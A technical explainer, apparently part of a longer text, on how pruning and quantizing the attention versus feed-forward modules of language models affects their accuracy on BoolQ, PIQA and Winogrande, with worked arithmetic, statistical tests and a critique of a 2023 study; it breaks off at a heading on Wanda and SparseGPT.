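# How pruning and quantizing attention and feed-forward modules affects the commonsense accuracy of language models

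## Transformer modules, pruning and quantization

Engineers have two main ways to make a trained language model smaller. Pruning deletes some of its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Most of the weights are in attention modules, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward modules, which transform each word's representation separately. The two kinds of module alternate through the model. If an engineer compresses only one kind, which choice reduces accuracy more, and what can we learn from the drop about what each kind does?

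Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, compared the effects of compressing attention and feed-forward modules in models of several designs. They tested the text-generating models on three sets of commonsense questions (BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande). In those models, pruning 30 to 50% of the weights reduced accuracy more when applied to the attention modules, while quantizing to 8 bits reduced it more when applied to the feed-forward modules. Module sensitivity therefore means the accuracy lost when one kind of module is compressed by a stated method at a stated strength.

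The main practical reason to compress a language model is to save memory. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, needs 54 GB of graphics memory at 16 bits per weight and 14.1 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits per weight also speeds up text generation. A model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for a single user each step multiplies the weight matrices by one vector (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*). The processor therefore spends more time fetching weights than calculating with them. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 produces about 136 tokens per second at 16 bits, 159 at 8 bits and 212 at 4 bits, according to Rakka and colleagues.

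### The path of one token through a block

The models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout but different weights, and each block has an attention module followed by a feed-forward module. LLaMA-7B is a useful example because Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B, the two decoder-only models in the 2023 comparison, derive from it. LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks, 32 attention heads per block, and a width of 4096, which means that a list of 4096 numbers represents each token between modules (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

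Call that list x. The block first normalizes x, bringing its numbers to a standard size, and then multiplies the result by three matrices of 4096 × 4096 weights. The products are the token's query, key and value. The model cuts each of them into 32 pieces of 128 numbers, one per head, and every head does the same calculation on its own pieces. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of each token that it may draw on, divides by the square root of 128, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. The head's result is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. For all tokens at once:

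Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, with d = 128

A fourth 4096 × 4096 matrix, the output matrix, combines the results of the 32 heads into one list of 4096 numbers. The block does not replace x with this list but adds it to x, a step known as the residual addition:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

The feed-forward module takes over from y, again after a normalization. Two matrices, the gate and the up-projection, each widen the token's 4096 numbers to 11,008. A function called Swish acts on the gate's output, leaving large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushing large negative ones toward zero. The module then multiplies the two lists element by element, and the down-projection brings the product back to 4096 numbers. With G, U and D for the three matrices and ⊗ for element-by-element multiplication:

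FF(y) = (Swish(yG) ⊗ yU) D

A second residual addition gives the block's output, z = y + FF(Norm(y)). The feed-forward module processes each token separately, so information from the rest of the text reaches a token only through attention.

The original transformer's feed-forward module had two matrices and no gate, and its inner width was conventionally four times the model's width. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed the gated version, which has three matrices, and cut the inner width by a third to keep the number of weights the same. Two thirds of 4 × 4096 is about 10,923, and the released model's configuration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, has the slightly larger 11,008.

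The residual additions let a model keep running with a module missing. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, used this property to remove whole modules. Without its attention module, a block computes y = x, so the input passes on unchanged. Setting every weight of the module's output matrix to zero has the same effect. Pruning more and more of a module's weights therefore ends in removing it, although a model with a partly pruned module can behave quite differently from one with the module intact or removed.

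### Decoder-only and encoder-decoder models

LLaMA is a decoder-only model with a single stack of blocks. A mask in the attention modules lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The prompt and the answer form one sequence, which the model extends token by token.

An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder processes the input text, and since that text is complete from the start, its attention modules work without the mask and every token can draw on every other. The decoder then generates the answer under the mask. Each decoder block has an additional attention module, cross-attention, which connects the two stacks and sits between the block's ordinary attention module (self-attention) and its feed-forward module. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, the queries for cross-attention come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's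 output. Flan-T5, which Google trained to follow instructions, has this design.

"Attention-only compression" therefore covers different things in the two designs. Namburi and colleagues counted cross-attention as attention, so in Flan-T5 their attention-only runs also compressed the decoder's only route to the question. In Vicuna no such route exists, since the question sits in the same sequence as the answer. (The study also covered encoder-only models such as BERT, which fill in missing words and do not generate text in this way.)

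### Counting the weights

The dimensions settle how many weights each kind of module holds. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the general formula for a LLaMA-style model, in which every block has four square attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. For LLaMA-7B:

- Attention: 4 × 4096 × 4096 × 32 = 2,147 million
- Feed-forward: 3 × 4096 × 11,008 × 32 = 4,329 million

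Attention has a third of the parameters and the feed-forward modules have two thirds, not counting the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. The normalizations add a negligible number.

Flan-T5-large is narrower but has more modules. A configuration on Hugging Face lists a width of 1024, a gated feed-forward module with an inner width of 2816, and 24 blocks in each stack. Each of the 24 encoder blocks has one attention module and each of the 24 decoder blocks has two, which makes 72 attention modules against 48 feed-forward modules:

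- Attention: 4 × 1024 × 1024 × 72 = 302 million
- Feed-forward: 3 × 1024 × 2816 × 48 = 415 million

Namburi and colleagues report 311 million weights in this model's feed-forward modules. This appears to be an error, since subtracting the 302 million attention weights from their total of 717 million leaves 415 million. Attention modules hold 42% of the model's weights, and a third of the attention weights, about 101 million, are in cross-attention.

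These counts complicate any comparison at equal percentages. Deleting half of LLaMA-7B's attention weights removes 1,074 million weights, while deleting half of its feed-forward weights removes 2,164 million. Pruning only about 25% of the feed-forward weights would remove as many as pruning half of the attention weights. Similarly, going from 16 bits to 4 saves about 3.2 GB in the attention modules and 6.5 GB in the feed-forward modules, before subtracting the small amount of space needed for extra numbers that quantization has to store. A test can hold either the percentage or the saving fixed, and the two methods may rank the modules differently.

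The imbalance between attention and feed-forward modules is larger in newer models. Many use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, making the key and value matrices smaller (*On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, 2025). Feed-forward modules have meanwhile grown. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists inner widths of 11,008 and 14,336 for models of the same width, 4096, and notes that the ratio of inner width to model width is rising. Attention's share of a block's parameters falls from 33% to 19% with the larger inner width and four query heads to each key and value head.

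### Pruning

Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero. The simplest rule for choosing them, magnitude pruning, ranks the weights by absolute value and zeroes the smallest. Take a row of six weights:

0.42, −0.07, 0.15, −0.90, 0.03, −0.28

At 50% sparsity three of them have to go. The smallest in absolute value are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15, which leaves:

0.42, 0, 0, −0.90, 0, −0.28

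If all six inputs to this row equal 1, pruning changes the output from −0.65 to −0.76, a modest error. But if the third input is 10 and the others are still 1, the full row gives 0.70 and the pruned row still gives −0.76. Magnitude pruning ignores activations, the numbers the model computes from a particular input, but a small weight can matter a good deal if it regularly multiplies a large activation. More careful methods therefore run sample text through the model first. *ACE-Compression* (2026), an evaluation of compression methods in current use, uses one such method, SparseGPT, which looks for the sparse matrix whose outputs on the sample are closest to those of the original.

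The example shows unstructured pruning, in which the zeros can fall anywhere in the row. This tends to preserve accuracy well, but *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) points out that the zeros don't reliably increase speed and that exploiting them requires special software. They also save no memory if the matrix is stored in the ordinary way. Structured pruning instead removes whole rows, columns, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller ordinary model that runs fast on ordinary hardware. The 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every group of four, lies between the two. *APQF* (2026) describes it as a compromise that some chips can run efficiently. In the row above, it would keep 0.42 and −0.90 from the first group.

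Removing a whole attention or feed-forward module is the coarsest form of structured pruning. Finer structured pruning removes different units from the two kinds of module. Heads exist only in attention, and *Prune, Update and Trim* reports that existing methods for pruning them do not transfer to grouped-query attention. Unstructured pruning is the easiest to apply in the same way to both kinds of module because it treats every matrix as a grid of numbers, and Namburi and colleagues used it for their module comparison.

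### Quantization

Pruning changes how many weights take part in the calculation. Quantization keeps them all and lowers the precision of each. In the common symmetric form, with b bits per number, the method first finds the largest absolute value in a group of numbers and derives from it a step size, the scale:

S = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

It then divides each number by S and stores the result rounded to the nearest integer. Multiplying the integer by S gives an approximation of the original number. With 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127, and with 4 bits from −7 to 7. For the same six weights, whose largest absolute value is 0.90, the scale is 0.90/127 ≈ 0.0071 at 8 bits and 0.90/7 ≈ 0.129 at 4 bits.

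| Original | Pruned, 50% sparsity | 8 bits: integer, recovered value | 4 bits: integer, recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 59, 0.418 | 3, 0.386 |
| −0.07 | 0 | −10, −0.071 | −1, −0.129 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 21, 0.149 | 1, 0.129 |
| −0.90 | −0.90 | −127, −0.900 | −7, −0.900 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 4, 0.028 | 0, 0 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −40, −0.283 | −2, −0.257 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changes each weight by at most 0.004. At 4 bits, the weight of −0.07 nearly doubles in magnitude and the weight of 0.03 becomes zero. Pruning sets the small weights to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged, while quantization shifts almost every weight a little.

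Pruning and quantization also respond differently to an extreme value. Suppose the fourth weight were −9.0 instead of −0.90. Magnitude pruning would delete the same three weights as before, but the 4-bit scale would grow tenfold to 1.29, and the other five weights would all round to zero. Because one outlier can ruin the precision of every number that shares its scale, it matters how many weights share a scale. A per-tensor scale covers a whole array, while finer schemes give a separate scale to each row of a matrix or to each short run of weights within a row. The current 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 use one scale for every 32 and 16 numbers, respectively (*DualQuant*, 2026).

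The effect of quantization also depends on which numbers the method rounds. Weight-only quantization stores the weight matrices in few bits and leaves the activations in floating point, usually at 16 bits. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest level, as in the table, and *OneComp* (2026) says this is often a strong baseline. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample activations to reduce the error in a layer's output. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes weight-only quantization to 3 or 4 bits as standard in deployment.

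Quantizing the activations as well lets the hardware multiply integers by integers, but it is harder to do without loss because activations change with every input, while weights are fixed and can be studied in advance. Some activations are also extremely large. These activation spikes typically occur at the input of a down-projection. A common remedy is to use a separate scale for each token, which confines the effect of an extreme value to the token where it occurs.

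Namburi and colleagues quantized weights and activations to 8 bits and reset the activation range during each run. Their result for feed-forward modules could therefore come from rounding the weights, the activations, or both. Separating these effects requires another run with the activations at full precision.

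## Measuring commonsense accuracy with BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande

Module sensitivity is a difference between two accuracy scores, so it is only as informative as the tests used to measure them. Every question in BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande has two possible answers. Namburi and colleagues reported the percentage drop in accuracy averaged over the three tests. This average doesn't show how much the tests differ or how high a model can score by guessing.

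### The three benchmarks

A BoolQ item pairs a yes/no question with a paragraph from Wikipedia. One question is whether Michigan has any nuclear power plants, and its paragraph mentions that three of them supply about 30% of the state's electricity. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, took the questions from anonymized Google searches. They kept queries that began with a word like "did" or "is" and returned a Wikipedia page in the first five results. Annotators discarded unclear questions, looked for a paragraph containing the answer, and marked the answer as yes or no. The paragraph simply asserts or denies what the question says in fewer than 40% of the items, and the rest require some inference. BoolQ's development set has about 3,270 items. Namburi and colleagues scored models on the development sets of all three benchmarks.

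PIQA tests physical commonsense. Each item gives a goal and two similar solutions, only one of which works. For making an outdoor pillow, for example, one solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a tin can. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, had crowd workers write the goals and both solutions. They showed the workers pages from Instructables, a site of do-it-yourself guides, because workers without such a prompt kept writing about forks and hammers. In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. The development set has about 1,840 items.

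A Winogrande item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates for filling it. For example, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the blank stands for whichever of them has less time to get ready for school. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues had crowd workers write these sentences in pairs that differ by one word, such as "more" instead of "less", which switches the correct answer. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 of 77,000 passed. The development set has 1,267 items. Researchers report results on it because the test set's labels are not public (*WinoWhat*, 2025).

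Sakaguchi and colleagues also filtered the questions with an algorithm called AFLite, which Bisk and colleagues later used for PIQA. A language model turns each item into a vector. For Winogrande, 64 linear classifiers each train on 10,000 random items and predict the answers to the rest from the vectors alone. If at least three quarters of the predictions for an item are correct, the item probably contains a giveaway, such as a cheerful sentence ending that matches the cheerful candidate. The algorithm deletes up to 500 such items per round and stops when it finds fewer than 500. This left only 12,282 Winogrande questions, including the development set.

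Unlike the other two, BoolQ was not filtered this way and, more importantly here, it supplies the evidence in a paragraph. When Clark and colleagues trained BERT on the task, it reached 64.5% accuracy with the question alone, 66.7% with the paragraph alone and 76.9% with both. Answering "yes" every time gives 62.2%. BoolQ therefore tests reading as well as stored knowledge. A compressed model may lose accuracy on it because its weights no longer store the relevant facts or because it no longer uses the paragraph well, which depends on attention.

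### How the harness picks an answer

Namburi and colleagues ran all three benchmarks in the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI. When a task offers a fixed set of answers, the harness scores each one by its log-likelihood as a continuation of the prompt, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes. An option's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the option's tokens in turn. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice, so the model does not write an answer. In BoolQ the options are "yes" and "no", and in PIQA they are the two solutions. For Winogrande-style sentences, Sakaguchi and colleagues describe filling the blank with each candidate and comparing the likelihoods of the two sentences.

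Longer answers are at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. Suppose one PIQA solution has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the other has five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The sums are −2.30 and −2.55, so the short solution scores higher. Divided by the number of tokens, they become −0.77 and −0.51, and the long solution scores higher. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports length-normalized accuracy for PIQA. Another correction scores each option a second time with an empty context to measure how likely its wording is regardless of the question. Comparing two compressed models is sound only if both are scored by the same rule. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the harness's developers, names sensitivity to the evaluation setup as one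 of the field's main problems.

Scoring by likelihood avoids having to extract an answer from free text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction rule for one model on a set of math problems, and accuracy rose from 23% to 57% on identical output. But likelihood scoring is an easy test, because a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still rank the right option above the wrong one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while exact match on a generated answer is standard for models with further training. Vicuna, WizardLM and Flan-T5 are in the second group. Likelihood scoring also does not measure calibration or the quality of explanations, which become relevant when whole attention modules are removed.

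### Baselines and the share of accuracy retained

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Namburi and colleagues list it as 62.1% for BoolQ, where that answer is "yes", and 50.4% for both PIQA and Winogrande. An uncompressed Vicuna-7B scores 76.6% on BoolQ, 77.8% on PIQA and 67.3% on Winogrande, so it beats the baseline by only 14.5 points on BoolQ, compared with 27.4 on PIQA and 16.9 on Winogrande.

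A percentage drop treats all those points alike. The alternative is to count only accuracy above the baseline and calculate what share of it the compressed model keeps:

Retention = (compressed − baseline) / (original − baseline)

Here is the formula at work on invented scores for one original model and two compressed versions, A and B.

| | BoolQ | PIQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
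| Majority baseline | 62.1 | 50.4 | 50.4 | |
| Original model | 77.1 | 77.4 | 68.4 | |
| A: accuracy | 68.1 | 68.4 | 59.4 | |
| A: percentage drop | 11.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| A: retention | 40% | 67% | 50% | 52% |
| B: accuracy | 56.1 | 74.7 | 66.6 | |
| B: percentage drop | 27.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| B: retention | −40% | 90% | 90% | 47% |

Version A loses nine points on every test. Its percentage drops are nearly equal, but it keeps two thirds of its above-baseline accuracy on PIQA and only 40% on BoolQ. The average drop also understates the loss. A model that fell to the baseline on all three tests, where it does no better than always giving the most common answer, would show an average drop of only 27%. A reported drop of 12% can therefore mean that about half of the measurable ability is gone.

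B is the less damaged version by average drop but the more damaged by average retention. Neither average describes it well, because B keeps almost all of its accuracy on two tests and falls below the baseline on the third. This could realistically happen, since attention pruning affects the three benchmarks unequally.

Retention on BoolQ can be negative because a model is guessing, or because it has drifted toward one answer while still understanding many of the questions. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random scores 50%, well below the baseline. A model that gets 90% of the "no" questions and 35% of the "yes" questions right scores 56%, also below the baseline, although it clearly tells the two kinds of question apart better than chance. Reporting how often the model answers "yes" would distinguish the two cases.

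The formula is also unstable when the original model is weak. The smaller Flan-T5-base scores 54.2% on Winogrande before any compression, less than four points above the baseline, so a one-point change in accuracy moves its retention by 26 percentage points. In such cases it is better to report the raw accuracy and note that the model had little accuracy above the baseline to lose.

### Sampling error and paired tests

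A single point can easily be chance. If the items are independent draws from a larger pool of possible questions, an accuracy p measured on N items has the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With Vicuna-7B's uncompressed scores this gives:

| | Items | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | about 3,270 | 76.6% | 0.7 points | ±1.5 |
| PIQA | about 1,840 | 77.8% | 1.0 points | ±1.9 |
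| Winogrande | 1,267 | 67.3% | 1.3 points | ±2.6 |

These tests are fairly large for the field. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Still, the error on Winogrande is large enough to hide the effect of mild compression. Its items may also carry less information than their number suggests, because twin sentences share most of their words and a model's results on them may be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. The compression method can also add noise. Namburi and colleagues found that the order of inputs in a batch shifted accuracy by up to about 1% under their 8-bit quantization, so they fixed the random seed.

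The original and compressed models answer the same questions, so a good analysis compares their answers item by item. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the sampling errors in the two scores largely cancel in the difference. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for such paired results in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to compressed language models. Their version ignores items that both models get right or both get wrong. It counts b, the items that only the original gets right, and c, the items that only the compressed model gets right. If compression did no harm, each item on which the models disagree would be equally likely to count toward b or c.

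Suppose a compressed model gets 70 Winogrande items wrong that the original got right, and 44 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is 26 items, or 2.1 points, lower. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, and the drop looks like noise. The paired test uses only the 114 items on which the models disagree. If compression made no real difference, each model would be equally likely to be right on each of these items, and the chance of the compressed model losing at least 70 would be about 1%. McNemar's original statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c) with b = 70 and c = 44, is 5.9, which is also beyond the usual 5% threshold of 3.8. Under the same assumption of no real change, the standard error of the difference is √(f / N), where f is the share of items on which the models disagree and N is the total number of items. Here it is 0.8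 points, less than half the figure for independent scores.

The most direct way to find out which module is more sensitive is to apply the test to the two compressed models. Let b be the number of items that only the attention-compressed model gets right, and c the number that only the feed-forward-compressed model gets right. Counting these requires both models' results on every item, which a table of accuracies does not include. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that runs their tests on the harness's output. The test is hardly necessary for gaps of ten or twenty points, but light pruning typically produces gaps of one or two.

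A test that finds no significant drop has not shown that the models are equally good. To show that, Singh argues, one should state in advance what difference would be negligible and then test whether the true difference lies within that margin. The number of items required depends on f and the margin m:

N = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √f / m)²

The constants correspond to a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. In the public Winogrande results that Singh collected, the median f was 9.2%. At a margin of two points, that requires about 1,420 items, but the development set has 1,267. Winogrande alone is therefore typically slightly too small to show that compression lowers accuracy by less than two points.

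### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

Dutta and colleagues compared five chat models with versions of them quantized by six methods. They counted flips, meaning answers that went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. The tests included PIQA and Winogrande but not BoolQ.

The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 77.2% on PIQA both at 16 bits and after 4-bit quantization with the bitsandbytes library. Yet 6.1% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, or about 112 items, 56 in each direction. On Winogrande, the same quantization raised its accuracy by half a percentage point and flipped 10.3% of its answers. The 70-billion-weight model's Winogrande accuracy did not change, though 5.8% of its answers flipped. Gentler compression caused far fewer flips. When GPTQ stored the weights in 8 bits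 and left the activations unquantized, 0.1% to 0.7% of PIQA answers flipped across the five models.

Random damage can repair as many answers as it breaks, even though there are more correct answers to break. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance changes the answers with the narrowest margins first, and a disproportionate share of these are wrong. The PIQA result above fits this explanation, since the 56 flips in each direction were 4% of the model's correct answers and 13% of its wrong ones.

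Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a compressed model. They had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and the largest Llama 2's grade fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of ten with the same 4-bit quantization. The evidence is weaker for small models, because the 13-billion-weight version's grade rose, which they attribute to noise in the grading.

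Singh later confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, using 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its quantized version. The models had 1.3 to 405 billion weights. The median share of flips was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracies, the two models still differed on which items they got right. Recent quantized releases flip about a third as many answers as those of 2023, but their changes in accuracy have shrunk in the same proportion.

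Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as a measure of damage. They ran an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B twice on a set of harder benchmarks, and 1.3% of the outcomes flipped because of rounding in the hardware. Changing the software or the chips raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Two 8-bit variants had almost the same share of flips, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy (0.8 points, a clear result on 25,282 items). Establishing that a model has become worse, and not just changed, therefore requires comparing the number of breaks (right answers that became wrong) with the number of repairs (wrong answers that became right).

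Both measures are useful for comparing modules. If quantizing the attention modules leaves accuracy unchanged but flips 8% of the answers, it would be wrong to infer that attention matters little to the task. The background rate of flips is probably low on PIQA and Winogrande, judging by the 8-bit GPTQ results, but researchers who report flips should run the original model twice to measure it.

### Faulty items, shortcuts and the room left at the top

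Some of the answer keys are wrong or debatable. Three of BoolQ's creators relabeled 110 items and disagreed with the key on 11, judging five to be errors and six to be ambiguous. A perfect reader would thus score around 90%. Bisk and colleagues searched the web and found that some of the models' "mistakes" on PIQA were correct. By majority vote, people score 94.9% on PIQA and 94.0% on Winogrande. Faulty items affect the original and compressed models alike, so they distort absolute scores more than comparisons, but they also add flips unrelated to ability.

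Shortcuts are a more serious objection, because a model that relies on them can lose accuracy without losing any commonsense. Filtering seems to have removed the simplest shortcuts from Winogrande, since BERT and its successor RoBERTa reached only about 52% when they saw just the words around the blank. However, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema, the kind of puzzle Winogrande set out to imitate, and that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. Sakaguchi and colleagues acknowledge departures from the original design, including the loss of some twins in filtering, but reply that ordinary people still find the questions easy. They also warn that high scores on such tests may overstate what models can do.

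Models may also have seen the items in training, since all three benchmarks date from 2019 and the answers to their development sets are public. Memorization would inflate the original model's score, and if compression erased the memorized answers, the drop in accuracy would look like a loss of reasoning. *WinoWhat* provides paraphrased versions of Winogrande sentences, which offer one way to check for this. If a compressed model lost much more accuracy on the original wording than on the paraphrases, memorization would be a likely cause.

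Models differ in how much room they have left to improve on these benchmarks. *WinoWhat* lists Winogrande scores of 69.2% to 80.2% for the Llama 2 family, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4. All of these models appeared before 2025, and stronger ones have presumably since narrowed the gap to the human score of 94%. A test that is easy for a model is also less sensitive to compression. Dutta and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes flipped 4% to 7% of answers on PIQA and 6% to 11% on the harder MMLU. Models with around 7 billion weights still have room to score higher or lower on all three benchmarks, but if a much stronger model kept its PIQA score after compression, that would be weak evidence of how well it handles harder tasks.

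## Pruning attention weights and feed-forward weights separately

*The Cost of Compression* and its workshop version, *Investigating the Impact of Compression on Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), report the same early comparison of attention and feed-forward modules. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, but the comparison is still useful because it applied one simple pruning rule to each kind of module separately, in three transformer designs. Attention was more sensitive to pruning in the models that generate text, but how far that result generalizes depends on how many weights a given percentage removes and on the rule for choosing them.

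### Models, groups and pruning rule

The two decoder-only models derived from LLaMA-7B were Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations shared by users, and WizardLM-7B, trained on instructions written by language models. The four encoder-decoder models were Flan-T5-base, Flan-T5-large and two LaMini-Flan-T5 models, which are Flan-T5 models trained further on data from ChatGPT. The seven encoder-only models, included for comparison, were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in two sizes each, and the smaller DistilBERT.

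Namburi and colleagues tested the encoder-only models on LAMA, a collection of about 50,000 sentences that each have one word missing, such as a composer's birthplace, and counted how often the model's top prediction was correct. They tested the other six models on BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande.

Each model had three series of runs. One pruned the matrices in the attention modules, including any cross-attention, another pruned those in the feed-forward modules, and the third pruned both. Each series used magnitude pruning at nine levels, from 10% to 90%. The models were not trained after pruning, because the aim was to find out how much knowledge from pretraining survived.

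The study calls this procedure global pruning, which usually means ranking all the weights in the group together and applying one threshold to every matrix. If the study uses the term this way, 40% is only an average, and individual matrices can lose much more or much less.

### Losses from 10% to 90% sparsity

The pruning-only results are plotted as curves with no table of values, so they are better for ranking the modules than for measuring the exact gap between them. Up to about 30% sparsity, accuracy hardly fell in the encoder-only, decoder-only or encoder-decoder models. Between 30% and 50%, pruning attention reduced accuracy more than pruning the feed-forward modules did in the decoder-only and encoder-decoder models, but less in the encoder-only models. Above 50%, accuracy fell rapidly whichever modules were pruned.

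Namburi and colleagues' statement that performance goes to zero at these high levels can be literally true only of LAMA, where a broken model almost never guesses the missing word. On the other three tests, random guessing still scores 50%, which for Vicuna is an average drop of about 32%. The vertical axis of the decoder-only plots therefore ends at −40%, while the axis for LAMA runs to −100%.

Pruning both kinds of module together always lowered accuracy the most. This is expected when each run prunes the same percentage of the modules it targets, because the combined run removes about as many weights as the two separate runs put together.

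The small loss at up to 30% sparsity may also depend on the choice of tests. Apple's *LLM-KICK* (2024), a test suite for compressed models that supports Vicuna, found significant losses on knowledge-intensive tasks, sometimes at only 25 to 30% sparsity. Models with at least half of their weights pruned were still good at retrieving and summarizing information from the prompt. BoolQ supplies its evidence in the prompt, so it probably understates how much stored knowledge a pruned model has lost.

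In a separate experiment, Namburi and colleagues pruned only the final layer, the matrix that turns the last block's output into a score for each token. Removing 20% of it lowered the accuracy of the decoder-only and encoder-decoder models nearly to the majority baseline. In Vicuna, that 20% is 26 million weights, or 0.4% of the model. The researchers take this as a sign that the final layer encodes a good deal of information. It may also be that damaging this matrix lowers accuracy wherever the model stores its knowledge, because the model uses it to compute every answer's likelihood.

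### Comparing equal numbers of weights

Namburi and colleagues list the parameter counts so that others can correct for the larger size of the feed-forward modules, but they do not make the correction themselves. Correcting for size makes attention look even more sensitive. Deleting 40% of Vicuna's attention weights removes 859 million weights, the same number as deleting about 20% of its feed-forward weights. The fair comparison is therefore between pruning attention by 40%, which does noticeable damage, and pruning the feed-forward modules by 20%, which does hardly any.

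| Model | Attention weights (millions) | Feed-forward weights (millions) | 40% of attention (millions) | Same number as a share of feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, WizardLM-7B | 2,147 | 4,329 | 859 | 20% |
| Flan-T5-large | 302 | 415 | 121 | 29% |
| Flan-T5-base | 85 | 113 | 34 | 30% |
| DistilBERT | 14 | 28 | 6 | 20% |

For Flan-T5-large, the table uses the corrected count of 415 million. The study's count of 311 million would make a comparison at equal percentages seem fair when it is not.

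Correcting for the number of weights removed has the opposite effect for encoder-only models. In these models, the feed-forward modules were more sensitive than the attention modules when the same percentage of each was pruned. Namburi and colleagues suggest this is because pruning the feed-forward modules removes more weights. If the same number of weights were removed from each, the difference might disappear or even reverse.

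The groups also seem to have differed slightly between models, judging by the parameter counts. BERT-large has 24 blocks and a width of 1024, so four attention matrices per block should hold 101 million weights. The study lists 75 million, enough for only three matrices per block, and its feed-forward count is 25 million too high. BERT-base and both RoBERTa models show the same pattern. The feed-forward group apparently included the attention module's output matrix. If so, "feed-forward pruning" in these four models also applied to a quarter of the attention weights, which weakens the contrast with Vicuna and Flan-T5. The counts for DistilBERT and ALBERT look correct.

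### Are the feed-forward modules overparameterized?

Namburi and colleagues found the result for Vicuna and Flan-T5 counterintuitive because they expected the larger modules to matter more. They suspect that the feed-forward modules are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need. This explanation comes close to restating the result unless it also leads to other predictions, for example that feed-forward modules tolerate rounding well. In the same study, however, 8-bit quantization hurt them more than it hurt attention.

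A competing explanation is the shared threshold. Suppose two matrices of equal size have normally distributed weights, with weights in the second typically twice as large. Deleting the smallest 40% of all the weights then removes 52% of the first matrix and 28% of the second. If the matrices within attention differ more in scale than those within the feed-forward modules, one of them could lose almost all its weights at a nominal 40% sparsity, causing the whole module to fail. Repeating the runs with exactly 40% sparsity in every matrix would test this.

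Magnitude pruning may also be worse at choosing which weights to remove in attention modules, because it ignores how large the inputs are. Alternatively, attention weights may be no more important than feed-forward weights, but attention may amplify errors more. A small error in the queries and keys changes the scores that enter the softmax, and therefore which tokens the model draws information from. Cross-attention cannot be the whole explanation, because Vicuna has none.

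Other pruning methods help separate these possibilities. If attention weights remain more sensitive than feed-forward weights under methods that account for inputs and don't use a shared magnitude threshold, the ranking is not just caused by the pruning rule.

### How Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights

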